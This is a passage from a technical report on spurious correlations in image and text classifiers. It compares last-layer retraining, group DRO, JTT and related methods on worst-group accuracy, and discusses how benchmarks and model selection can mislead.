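| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

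With held-out data, the refit averages 81.5%, compared with 82.0% for group DRO. The refit needs group labels only for the validation set, but it also fits parameters to that set.

Retraining more of the network on the same balanced data lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 93.1% after retraining only the last layer, 90.7% after retraining the last block of layers and 35.6% after retraining the whole network. The balanced set has enough examples to reweight the existing features but too few to learn new ones.

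### Core features in networks that score 0%

In the Dominoes experiment mentioned earlier, the top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label in training. Depending on the version, the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The networks relied on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. To test what these networks had learned about the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues froze their features and fitted a logistic regression to a balanced set. The regression recovered the label with 99% worst-group accuracy for the 7s and 9s and with high accuracy for the clothes, but not for the vehicles. When the shortcut matched only 95% or 99% of the training labels, accuracy came close to the achievable maximum on all three versions.

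A control experiment weakens part of this result. The team trained networks on the top halves alone, then refitted the last layer to classify the bottom halves. Although these networks had never seen a 9 or a coat, they reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. On the clothes and vehicles, they did about as well as the networks trained on whole images with a perfect shortcut. Only the result on the 7s and 9s therefore shows that a network learned something specific to the core feature when the shortcut was perfect.

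Features can also survive in a weakened form. On coloured digits in five classes, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 0% to 77.3% for a network trained with a perfect colour shortcut, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the shortcut.

Refitting the last layer may work on Waterbirds because the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its score for the bird on plain grey and its score for the background alone. If the contributions add up this way, the last layer can reduce the background's contribution and keep the bird's. Even a network trained with no minority images reached 89.9% after a refit on balanced data that included them. The refit does need those images, since DFR scored only 48.2% in the earlier comparison where neither minority group appeared before testing.

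### What group DRO changes

If ordinary features are good enough, group DRO may owe its success to a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by applying the same refit to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Training method | Before the refit | After the refit |
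|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The refit removed group DRO's lead of almost 22 points. Across the six image and text datasets, no method designed for group robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points after the refit. The last layers of the best group DRO networks were already close to optimal, and these networks gained from the refit only on satellite images, where it also adapted them to more recent photographs.

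The same test helps explain why group DRO needs early stopping. Networks from late in training often had poor worst-group accuracy, but refitting the last layer restored much of it, so long training had mainly damaged the weighting of the features. Strong weight decay also improved the last layer more than the features, since networks trained without it did about as well as any after the refit on most datasets.

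Waterbirds is weak evidence for this conclusion because pretraining on ImageNet, a photo collection, already teaches a network to recognise birds, and almost any training method would leave those features usable. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% by refitting the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. Without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds after the refit. CelebA is a better test because training on it clearly improves the features. Refitting the last layer gave 73.1% with pretrained features alone and 88.3% after training on CelebA.

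The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the training objective. Izmailov and colleagues trained 236 image networks and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after the refit. ConvNeXt, a newer architecture pretrained on more images, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ERM and a refit. But a refit rarely improved on the original last layer for a set of chest X-rays in which the shortcut was a drain used to treat the disease.

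### When the refit is not enough

Retraining only the last layer has limits even on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on images with altered textures, and the share of its decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion, and no malignant case did. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for the refit and the test.

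| Group | ERM | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the group that was worst under ERM rises from 64.4% to 85.8%. After the refit, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rises only to 77.7%.

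The patch also explains less of the original failure than the experiment's design suggests. Under ERM, adding a patch to a malignant lesion hardly changed accuracy. Class imbalance is a more likely explanation for the low scores on both malignant groups, since benign training images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. After the refit, adding a patch raised accuracy on both benign and malignant lesions, possibly because the classifier learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

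Activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neuron responds to, gave more direct evidence of a remaining shortcut. The refit set 96% of the weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to patches. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A linear layer gives each neuron a single weight, so it cannot keep such a neuron's response to lesions while removing its response to patches. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps can be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

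Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, give a theory of when mixed features cause serious harm. They analyse a linear network with two layers. The label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η_c², and in training the shortcut equals the label plus noise of variance η_s². With unlimited data, the training loss is lowest when the weights are

$$\text{core: } \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

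Training gives the noisier cue less weight. In the simplest case, the network has one feature that mixes the core and shortcut cues this way, and the shortcut becomes pure noise after training. Suppose the core noise has variance 1 and the shortcut noise has variance 4, so the feature is 80% core and 20% shortcut. Refitting the last layer multiplies the feature by 1.25 to bring the core weight up to 1. The shortcut noise then has a weight of 0.25 and adds 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to an unavoidable squared error of 1. If the variances are swapped, the refit has to multiply the feature by 5. The shortcut noise then has a weight of 4 and adds 16 to an unavoidable error of 4, so the total error is five times the minimum.

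To test this on Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels to make the core feature noisier, while the background still contradicted the label in 5% of training images. They then refitted a classifier on three sets of ResNet-50 features. They report accuracy for the worse of two groups defined by background alone, so their results are not comparable with the four-group figures above.

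| Labels flipped | Pretrained features, frozen | After ERM | Freeze then train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

As the theory predicts, ERM training helped when the core feature was less noisy than the background and hurt when the core feature was noisier. On Dominoes images, its effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12 points. Error correction did not solve this problem. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, JTT's features gave only 78.6% accuracy, probably because JTT upweighted the mislabelled images.

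The last column of the table shows results for Ye and colleagues' proposed remedy. It extracts the main directions of variation from the pretrained features without using labels, freezes them as a quarter of the final features, and trains the rest by ERM. It averaged 93.1% over six noise levels, compared with 91.4% for ERM. But the frozen pretrained features alone averaged 92.9%, so most of the benefit on this dataset came from leaving the pretrained features unchanged.

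### Fitting the classifier on unseen examples

Once a network has memorised its training examples, its features separate the labels on those examples, even in the rare groups, so refitting the last layer on them doesn't show which features will work on new examples. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, therefore train the network by ERM on one part of the training data, without group labels, and refit the last layer with group DRO on the other part.

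The table compares worst-group accuracies when the second part is 30% of the training data. Group DRO in the first column uses group labels for the whole training set.

| Dataset | Group DRO, all training data | Last layer, data already seen | Last layer, separate 30% | Whole network, separate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 75.2% | 89.6% | 79.8% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 69.2% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
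| MultiNLI | 77.7% | 67.9% | 77.9% | 75.1% |
| CivilComments | 70.5% | 67.6% | 68.6% | 69.1% |

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on a separate 30% of the training data worked far better than retraining it on data the network had already seen, even though the separate portion contained only about 17 waterbirds on land and the seen data contained all 56. Group DRO also worked better on the last layer alone than on the whole network on three of the four datasets, because a linear layer has less capacity to memorise.

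Holding out more examples to refit the classifier leaves fewer for learning features. On Waterbirds, holding out 10% gave 83.5%, and 30% and 50% gave almost the same result. On MultiNLI, 30% was better than either 10% or 50%. When some groups are very small, developers can save all of those groups' examples for the refit. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the features without minority examples, then refitted the classifier on balanced training data that included them. On three of the four datasets, this beat using all the training data for both stages, with gains of 8 points on CelebA and 8.5 on CivilComments.

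The refitting method matters most for text. Using the same MultiNLI features, Nguyen and colleagues reached 78.0% with group DRO but 64.0% with subsampling. DFR, which also subsamples, reached 74.7%, but it averages ten fits and uses the larger validation set.

### Adapters for pretrained models

Retraining a large pretrained model can be too expensive, and developers who use one through an online service may receive only its features. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, studied what can be done with frozen features, mainly from CLIP. CLIP can classify without further training by comparing an image's features with those of a phrase such as "photo of a waterbird". The researchers compared this zero-shot method with two small classifiers trained by ERM. One was a linear layer. The other was an adapter, a network with two layers that transforms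 the features u before the comparison:

$$f(u) = W_2^{\top} \max(0,\, W_1^{\top} u)$$

The table shows worst-group accuracies with CLIP's ResNet-50 version, which is small by 2026 standards.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear layer | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 11.9% | 36.1% |
| Living-17 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 70.7% |

Both classifiers helped on Living-17, where the training groups are balanced. Both did great harm on CelebA, and the linear layer also did great harm on Waterbirds. Freezing the features therefore does not protect against the shortcut if the new layer learns it from unbalanced data.

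Zhang and Ré observed that when CLIP does badly on a group, it often places that group's images far from others of the same class. Their contrastive adapter pulls together distant images of the same class and pushes apart nearby images of different classes, without group labels for the training data. It raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over the zero-shot method across all nine benchmarks they tried. It trains at most 1% as many parameters as methods that retrain a whole network. Because an adapter is not linear, it may separate cues that a refitted last layer cannot.

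### Changing the features during training

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty that acts on the features themselves as well as on the last layer. Their method, SCER, computes the average features of each group. The difference between groups with the same label but different attributes gives a spurious direction, Δ_spur. The difference between groups with the same attribute but different labels gives a core direction, Δ_core. For a classifier with weights w and features with covariance Σ, the reliance on each direction is

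$$R_{\text{spur}} = \frac{w \cdot \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma w}}, \qquad R_{\text{core}} = \frac{w \cdot \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma w}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the score, so on Waterbirds R_spur measures how many standard deviations the score moves, on average, when the background changes but the kind of bird stays the same. SCER adds λ_spur R_spur − λ_core R_core to a worst-group loss.

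Park and colleagues motivate this with a formula for worst-group error, which in the usual case is

$$\text{worst-group error} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{spur}} - \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{core}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R_core = 3 and R_spur = 1, the error is 15.9%. Reducing R_spur to zero lowers it to 6.7%.

The clearest gains are on coloured digits with very strong shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

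| Coloured digits | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches 80% of labels | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Colour matches 95% of labels | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| Colour matches 99% of labels | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| One group missing from training | 44.1% | 59.6% |

On the standard datasets, still with ResNet-50 and BERT, SCER scored 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 76.8% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. It beat group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds, but the group DRO baseline of 78.6% is well below the 86% to 91% in most other papers. Its leads on CelebA and MultiNLI were 2.4 and 0.8 points. Park and colleagues also tested ElRep, which penalises the size of the final-layer features. ElRep matched SCER on CelebA but scored only 46.5% on the coloured digits with an 80% match.

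SCER is more demanding than a refit because it needs group labels or inferred groups throughout training. Training can also lower SCER's penalty by changing only w. Refitting the last layers of SCER and ERM networks on the same balanced data would show how much of SCER's gain comes from better features.

### Deciding whether to refit or retrain

Developers can use the same comparison to find which part of their own network causes the problem. They need held-out examples with group labels, split into separate sets for fitting the classifier, choosing the penalty and testing.

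1. Refit the last layer on the ERM network's features and record the accuracy of every group, including those that did well before.
2. Fit the same classifier to the pretrained features from which the network started.
3. If neither result is good enough, train one network with group DRO or a feature penalty, and refit its last layer on the same data.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
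| The refit on ERM features reaches the accuracy needed in every group | ERM learned the core feature but weighted it badly | Keep the features and use the refitted layer |
| The pretrained features do better than the ERM features | Training on the task weakened the core feature | Use the pretrained features or an adapter, or freeze part of the features |
| The network from step 3 does better after its refit | Its training produced better features | Retrain the network |
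| All refits do well on the fitting data but badly on the test data | The classifier has overfitted | Strengthen the penalty or label more examples |
| All refits do badly even on the fitting data | The features lack the core feature, or the labels are noisy | Check the labels, then try an adapter or a better pretrained model |

Small differences in these scores mean little, because an accuracy of 90% on a group of 100 test images has a standard error of 3 points. If the refit scores higher, developers should also edit the suspected shortcut in some test images and check that the score barely changes, since worst-group accuracy can improve while some neurons still respond to the shortcut.

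## Choosing settings and comparing methods

Each method has settings to choose, such as penalty strength, training length or the extra weight on the error set. Most methods that train without group labels still need those labels to choose the settings.

### Group labels used for tuning

Liu and colleagues tuned three such methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracies on test data.

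| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Ordinary training (ERM) scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when tuned for the worst group using group labels. All three methods scored lower than this when tuned without group labels.

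Tuning for average accuracy tends to reject the settings that correct the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the JTT model with the best worst-group accuracy had an average accuracy of 93.3%, 4 points below ERM. Tuning can even select an upweighting factor of 1, which makes JTT the same as ERM. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average usually led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, which make it easier to memorise rare groups.

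JTT still saves a lot of labelling. The validation sets have 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA, about a quarter and an eighth the size of the training sets. But developers must already know which attribute to label.

### How many labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller validation sets. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% with the full set, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it was 81.1% with the three larger sets and 82.2% with a twentieth. According to the caption, the drop at one twentieth was on CelebA, but in the results it is on Waterbirds. The main text is consistent with the results, since it describes 119 examples on Waterbirds (a tenth) and 993 on CelebA (a twentieth) as enough.

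Only a few of these examples come from the worst group. The full validation sets contain 133 waterbirds on land and 182 blond men (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026, *SAGE*). If the smaller sets kept the same proportions, about 13 waterbirds on land and 9 blond men were enough, while 7 waterbirds on land were too few. These results don't establish a minimum, because another random sample of the same size could have led to different settings. Small samples can work for JTT because good and bad settings differ by 20 points or more.

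They are much less useful for choosing between similar models. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n examples is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table shows this for an accuracy of 80%. The last column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which is suitable for small samples.

| Validation examples in the group | Standard error | 95% interval when 80% are right |
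|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 67% to 89% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76% to 83% |

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 90% on a group, and their errors are independent. On 10 examples, the worse model scores higher 16% of the time and ties 21% of the time. With 500 examples it almost never scores higher, but 500 are still too few to reliably distinguish 80% from 82%. In practice, two models often fail on the same examples, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

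Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups, and each group has 50 validation examples, its lowest score averages about 74%. Choosing the best of many settings biases the chosen model's score upward, because chance has usually raised the highest score. Developers therefore need separate test data to measure the model they choose.

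### Selecting a model without group labels

The simplest alternative is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. It requires only class labels. In their benchmark of 20 algorithms, Yang and colleagues found it "surprisingly effective" for choosing models.

How well worst-class accuracy detects a shortcut depends on the validation data. When the groups have their training proportions, a rule that uses only the background gets 95% of both waterbirds and landbirds right, so worst-class accuracy would rank it above a rule that uses the bird and is right 90% of the time. On the Waterbirds validation set, where each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, the background-only rule scores 50% on both classes and ranks below the rule that uses the bird.

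This validation set therefore provides group information even if nobody reads the group labels. Plain average accuracy also does so, unless the evaluator weights the groups by their training shares. A developer whose validation data come from the same source as the training data would not have this advantage.

On CelebA, where the validation set roughly keeps the training proportions, worst-class accuracy can help for a different reason. Blond people are the rarer class, and ERM is less accurate on them. Selecting for accuracy on blond people favours models that predict "blond" more often, which should also help blond men. But 94% of the blond people in the validation set are women, so the score depends little on accuracy for blond men.

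Another approach infers groups and balances the validation data across them. Luo and colleagues cluster the training images of each class by their CLIP features and train an image generator on the clusters. They then merge similar clusters and generate the same number of images for each merged cluster. These images replace the labelled, balanced data used to refit the last layer in deep feature reweighting (DFR). The table compares worst-group accuracies after refitting the same ERM networks on labelled images and on generated sets of three sizes. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs.

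| Dataset | ERM | Labelled images | Generated, small | Generated, medium | Generated, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 89.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| CelebA | 44.6% | 62.8% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 69.5% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 73.4% |

The generated sets usually helped a lot, but on MetaShift the small set did worse than ERM and the large one did best. Developers without group labels would have no obvious way to choose between them. The threshold for merging clusters also differs between datasets.

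Luo and colleagues report that 93.7% of Waterbirds images share the majority background of their cluster, but treating each class as a single cluster would give 86.0%. CelebA provides much better evidence that the clusters reveal the shortcut, because clustering raises the equivalent figure for gender from 58.0% to 98.2%.

### A test with two validation images per minority group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with scarce data and strong shortcuts. They used five image tasks, each with two labels:

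- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut;
- CelebA Smiling: whether a person is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut;
- CelebA Blond: whether a person is blond, with gender as the shortcut;
- Camelyon17: whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases, with the colouring of each hospital's images as the shortcut;
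- Follicles: whether an ovarian follicle is at an early or a growing stage, with its size as the shortcut.

They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. This left two minority groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other was split 98 to 2, which left only one minority group of that size. Follicles kept its natural proportions.

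Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset by ERM, then applied each correction to the same network. They ran group DRO and DFR with true group labels and, where possible, again with inferred labels. They inferred the labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by heatmaps of the features that influenced the network's predictions.

The table also includes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which doesn't use group labels. CFKD edits images until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. Many of these images belong to minority groups. The table's figures are worst-group test accuracies.

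| Dataset | Before correction | DFR, true labels | DFR, inferred | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | none | 42.7% | none | 84.4% |
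| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | none | 39.4% | none | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | none | 43.0% | none | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | none | 53.9% | none | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Average of all nine | 22.3% | 35.8% | | 48.4% | | 63.4% |

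"None" means that SpRAy produced no usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender usually marked the clusters by hand, using what they knew about the shortcut. The labels were highly accurate only on Squares.

On the five datasets with both kinds of label, inferred labels lowered DFR's average from 44.0% to 38.6% and group DRO's from 51.2% to 48.7%. Individual results varied much more, with group DRO falling from 75.6% to 38.6% on asymmetric Camelyon17 but rising from 4.8% to 40.8% on symmetric Smiling. Only 20% of the images in one of the minority groups inferred for Smiling belonged there, so better labels can't explain the rise.

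Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to the validation sets. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They chose models by average group accuracy, the mean over the four groups, and one image from a minority group changes this score by 12.5 points. In the symmetric datasets, a model that classifies half of each minority group correctly has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If errors were independent, a search over 50 such models would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that gets all four right. Real models share errors, so the true figure is probably lower.

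The problem was worse for methods with more settings, such as RR-ClArC, which penalises the network's sensitivity to the direction in its features that represents the shortcut. On symmetric Smiling, its average group accuracy was 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with inferred ones. Yet one of the 20 models with the best validation scores under inferred labels did about as well on test data as the best model with true labels. Training had produced a good model, but the mislabelled validation images led to the choice of a worse one.

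CFKD's settings can also be chosen without group labels. Delzer and Bender chose how long to train it by the share of edited images whose class had changed according to the teacher. But the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so CFKD used information that was unavailable to the other methods. Bender was also first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD.

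The study also used group DRO and DFR in unfavourable ways. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it began with one that had already fitted most of its training data and so had little loss left to reduce. DFR works best on held-out data, but on every dataset except Follicles it had only 32 images, all from the training set. With 372 images on Follicles, it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy in the table. The low scores elsewhere were measured when examples were very scarce, so they don't contradict the better results with hundreds of minority examples.

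### Reading a published comparison

The main table in *SAGE* (September 2026) shows how much information a score can leave out. The version below adds the origin of each result. SAGE trains on real and generated images, then refits the last layer on the generated balanced set. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained model relies on, then trains the model further. DISC looks for concepts whose relationship with the label is unstable.

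| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | earlier papers |
| DFR | validation, for refitting | 92.9% | 88.3% | earlier paper |
| JTT | validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | earlier paper |
| JTT | none | not given | 40.6% | earlier paper |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4% | 78.0% | earlier paper |
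| DISC | none | 88.7% | not given | earlier paper |
| SAGE | none | 89.5% | 85.7% | new runs |

A comparison is fair when the methods use the same labels. SAGE leads JTT on CelebA by 4.6 points if JTT has labels for tuning and by 45.1 points if it does not. Listing a method's labels as "None" also leaves out other sources of information. SAGE uses CLIP and an image generator, both trained on large collections of captioned images, and its classifier uses training settings from the 2019 group DRO experiments, which used group labels.

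Copied figures can also combine results from different models. For JTT without group labels on CelebA, the original table gives a worst-group accuracy of 40.6% and an average accuracy of 88.0%. The 40.6% comes from the model that Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy, but the 88.0% matches the one they tuned for worst-group accuracy. The row for Learning from Failure has the same problem. The table also omits the Waterbirds results for both methods without group labels, although Liu and colleagues published them.

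A baseline's score can differ even within one paper. Luo and colleagues' main table lists DFR at 88.3% on CelebA, a figure copied from the original DFR paper, but DFR scores 62.8% in their own run. They explain that their run fitted the last layer once, without the repeated subsampling and L1 penalty of standard DFR. Using the generated images therefore gave scores up to 19.8 points above a weakened version of DFR, but below the published version.

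The ± figures in results tables usually describe variation between training runs. SAGE reports 89.5% ± 0.1 on Waterbirds, but all three runs use the same test images. If the worst group is the 642 waterbirds on land, the standard error from sampling those images is about 1.2 points, so SAGE's lead of 0.8 points over DISC is weak evidence that it is better. On CelebA, the worst group probably has 180 test images, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points. SAGE's lead of 7.7 points over MaskTune is more convincing, but MaskTune dates from 2022, and the main table includes no competing method without group labels that is newer than 2023.

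Datasets with the same name can pose different problems. The MetaShift data used by Yang and colleagues have 2,276 training images, and ERM reaches 82.1% worst-group accuracy. Luo and colleagues use a version with 1,024 training images, on which ERM reaches 64.2%. All the test animals in this version are on or near shelves, a background that never appears in training. The test set therefore has only two groups, cats and dogs, so worst-group accuracy is the same as worst-class accuracy.

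### Whether the benchmark measures the right thing

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose three tests for a benchmark. Ordinary training should fail on it because of the shortcut, its scores should distinguish between methods, and its ranking of methods should agree with those of similar benchmarks. Results from the other studies raise doubts about several common datasets on each test.

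CivilComments may not pass the first test, because class imbalance probably causes much of the failure there. In the larger version of MetaShift, there is little failure to correct.

Whether MultiNLI passes the second test depends on which methods are being compared. It clearly separates group DRO from subsampling, but in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, no method without group labels clearly beat ERM on it, so it is little help in choosing among methods of that kind.

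Rankings also change between datasets that seem alike. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, SPARE beat the group predictor on Waterbirds but lost to it on CelebA. Delzer and Bender found that the ranking reversed even between two versions of the same dataset, with CFKD beating DFR by 22.9 points on symmetric Camelyon17 but losing to it by 24.3 points on the asymmetric version. Averaging over benchmarks hides such reversals, so Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

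## What is lost when the worst group improves

When worst-group accuracy rises, accuracy on the other groups usually falls, which the worst-group figure does not show. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with group DRO instead of ERM, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4%, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. In the 2021 experiments by Liu and colleagues, JTT's average accuracy on CelebA was 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM. The table shows the changes from ERM, in percentage points, on all four of their datasets.

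| Dataset | JTT, average | JTT, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | −4.0 | +14.1 | −3.8 | +18.8 |
| CelebA | −7.6 | +33.9 | −2.7 | +41.7 |
| MultiNLI | −3.8 | +4.7 | −1.0 | +9.8 |
| CivilComments | −1.5 | +11.9 | −3.7 | +12.5 |

### The cost in errors

The 3.5-point drop in average accuracy applies to far more cases than the gain of almost 28 points in the worst group. The next table gives the 2019 Waterbirds results as errors per 10,000 cases in the training proportions, assuming that waterbirds on land are the worst group under both models.

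| Group | Cases | Errors, ERM | Errors, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 117 | 42 | 10 |
| All other groups | 9,883 | 258 | 640 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 650 |

Group DRO prevents about 32 errors on waterbirds on land and adds about 382 elsewhere, or about 12 for each error it prevents. This assumes that waterbirds on land are the worst group under both models. Landbirds on water could be the worst group instead, because ERM can do about equally badly on both minority groups. In the run by Liu and colleagues, its accuracies on the two were less than a percentage point apart. If landbirds on water were the worst group under both models, group DRO would prevent about 106 errors in that group and add about 456 elsewhere, or about four for each error it prevents.

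Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the cases the model will be used on. Under the first assumption, and if the other groups keep their training proportions relative to one another, group DRO makes fewer total errors once waterbirds on land exceed about 12% of cases, ten times their share of the training data. If all groups appear in their training proportions, group DRO is still the better choice when an error on a waterbird on land does at least 12 times as much harm as any other error.

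Average accuracy can rise rather than fall when it is measured on a different mixture of groups. Yang and colleagues found that group DRO raised it from 84.1% to 88.8% on the evenly split Waterbirds test set.

### Which part of the cost is avoidable

Some drop in accuracy on the training mixture can be unavoidable, because the shortcut carries real information there. The most accurate rule for that mixture uses every cue that helps, so a rule that ignores the shortcut can at best match it. In the two-cue example at the start of this report, ignoring the shortcut lowered accuracy by 5 points. If the core cue had been more reliable than the shortcut, accuracy would not have dropped, because the best rule would already have followed the core cue whenever the two disagreed. Better core features therefore reduce the unavoidable drop.

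The rest of the loss in average accuracy comes from the training method. On CelebA, group DRO beat JTT by 4.9 points on average and 7.8 points in the worst group, so at least 4.9 of the 7.6 points of average accuracy that JTT lost were not necessary for its improvement in the worst group. Group DRO has the advantage of group labels for the training data, while JTT unnecessarily gives extra weight to many examples.

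The loss in average accuracy also depends on the training settings. In the 2019 Waterbirds experiments, group DRO with standard regularisation raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points without lowering average accuracy (97.4%, compared with 97.3% for ERM). A strong L2 penalty added a further 7.7 points in the worst group but lowered the average by 0.8 points. Adjusting for group size then added 5.9 points and lowered the average by 2.9, by far the largest loss per point gained.

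Published results suggest that most of group DRO's loss of average accuracy on Waterbirds is avoidable. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists six methods with a worst-group accuracy between 90.2% and 90.9% on this dataset. Their average accuracies range from 92.4% to 97.0%, compared with 97.3% for ERM. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), refitted on training data, has the highest average of the six. Most of the figures come from separate papers, so small differences mean little, but these averages differ by up to 4.6 points.

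Raising worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy is harder on CelebA. In the same list, the methods that reach at least 89% in the worst group have average accuracies between 91.2% and 92.8%, about 2 to 4 points below ERM. LEIA, which adjusts the classifier's outputs along the few feature directions where the classifier's errors are concentrated, matches ERM's average accuracy but reaches only 85.0% in the worst group.

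Average accuracy can also hide a transfer of errors between minority groups, as when correcting one shortcut increases a model's reliance on another.

### Precision

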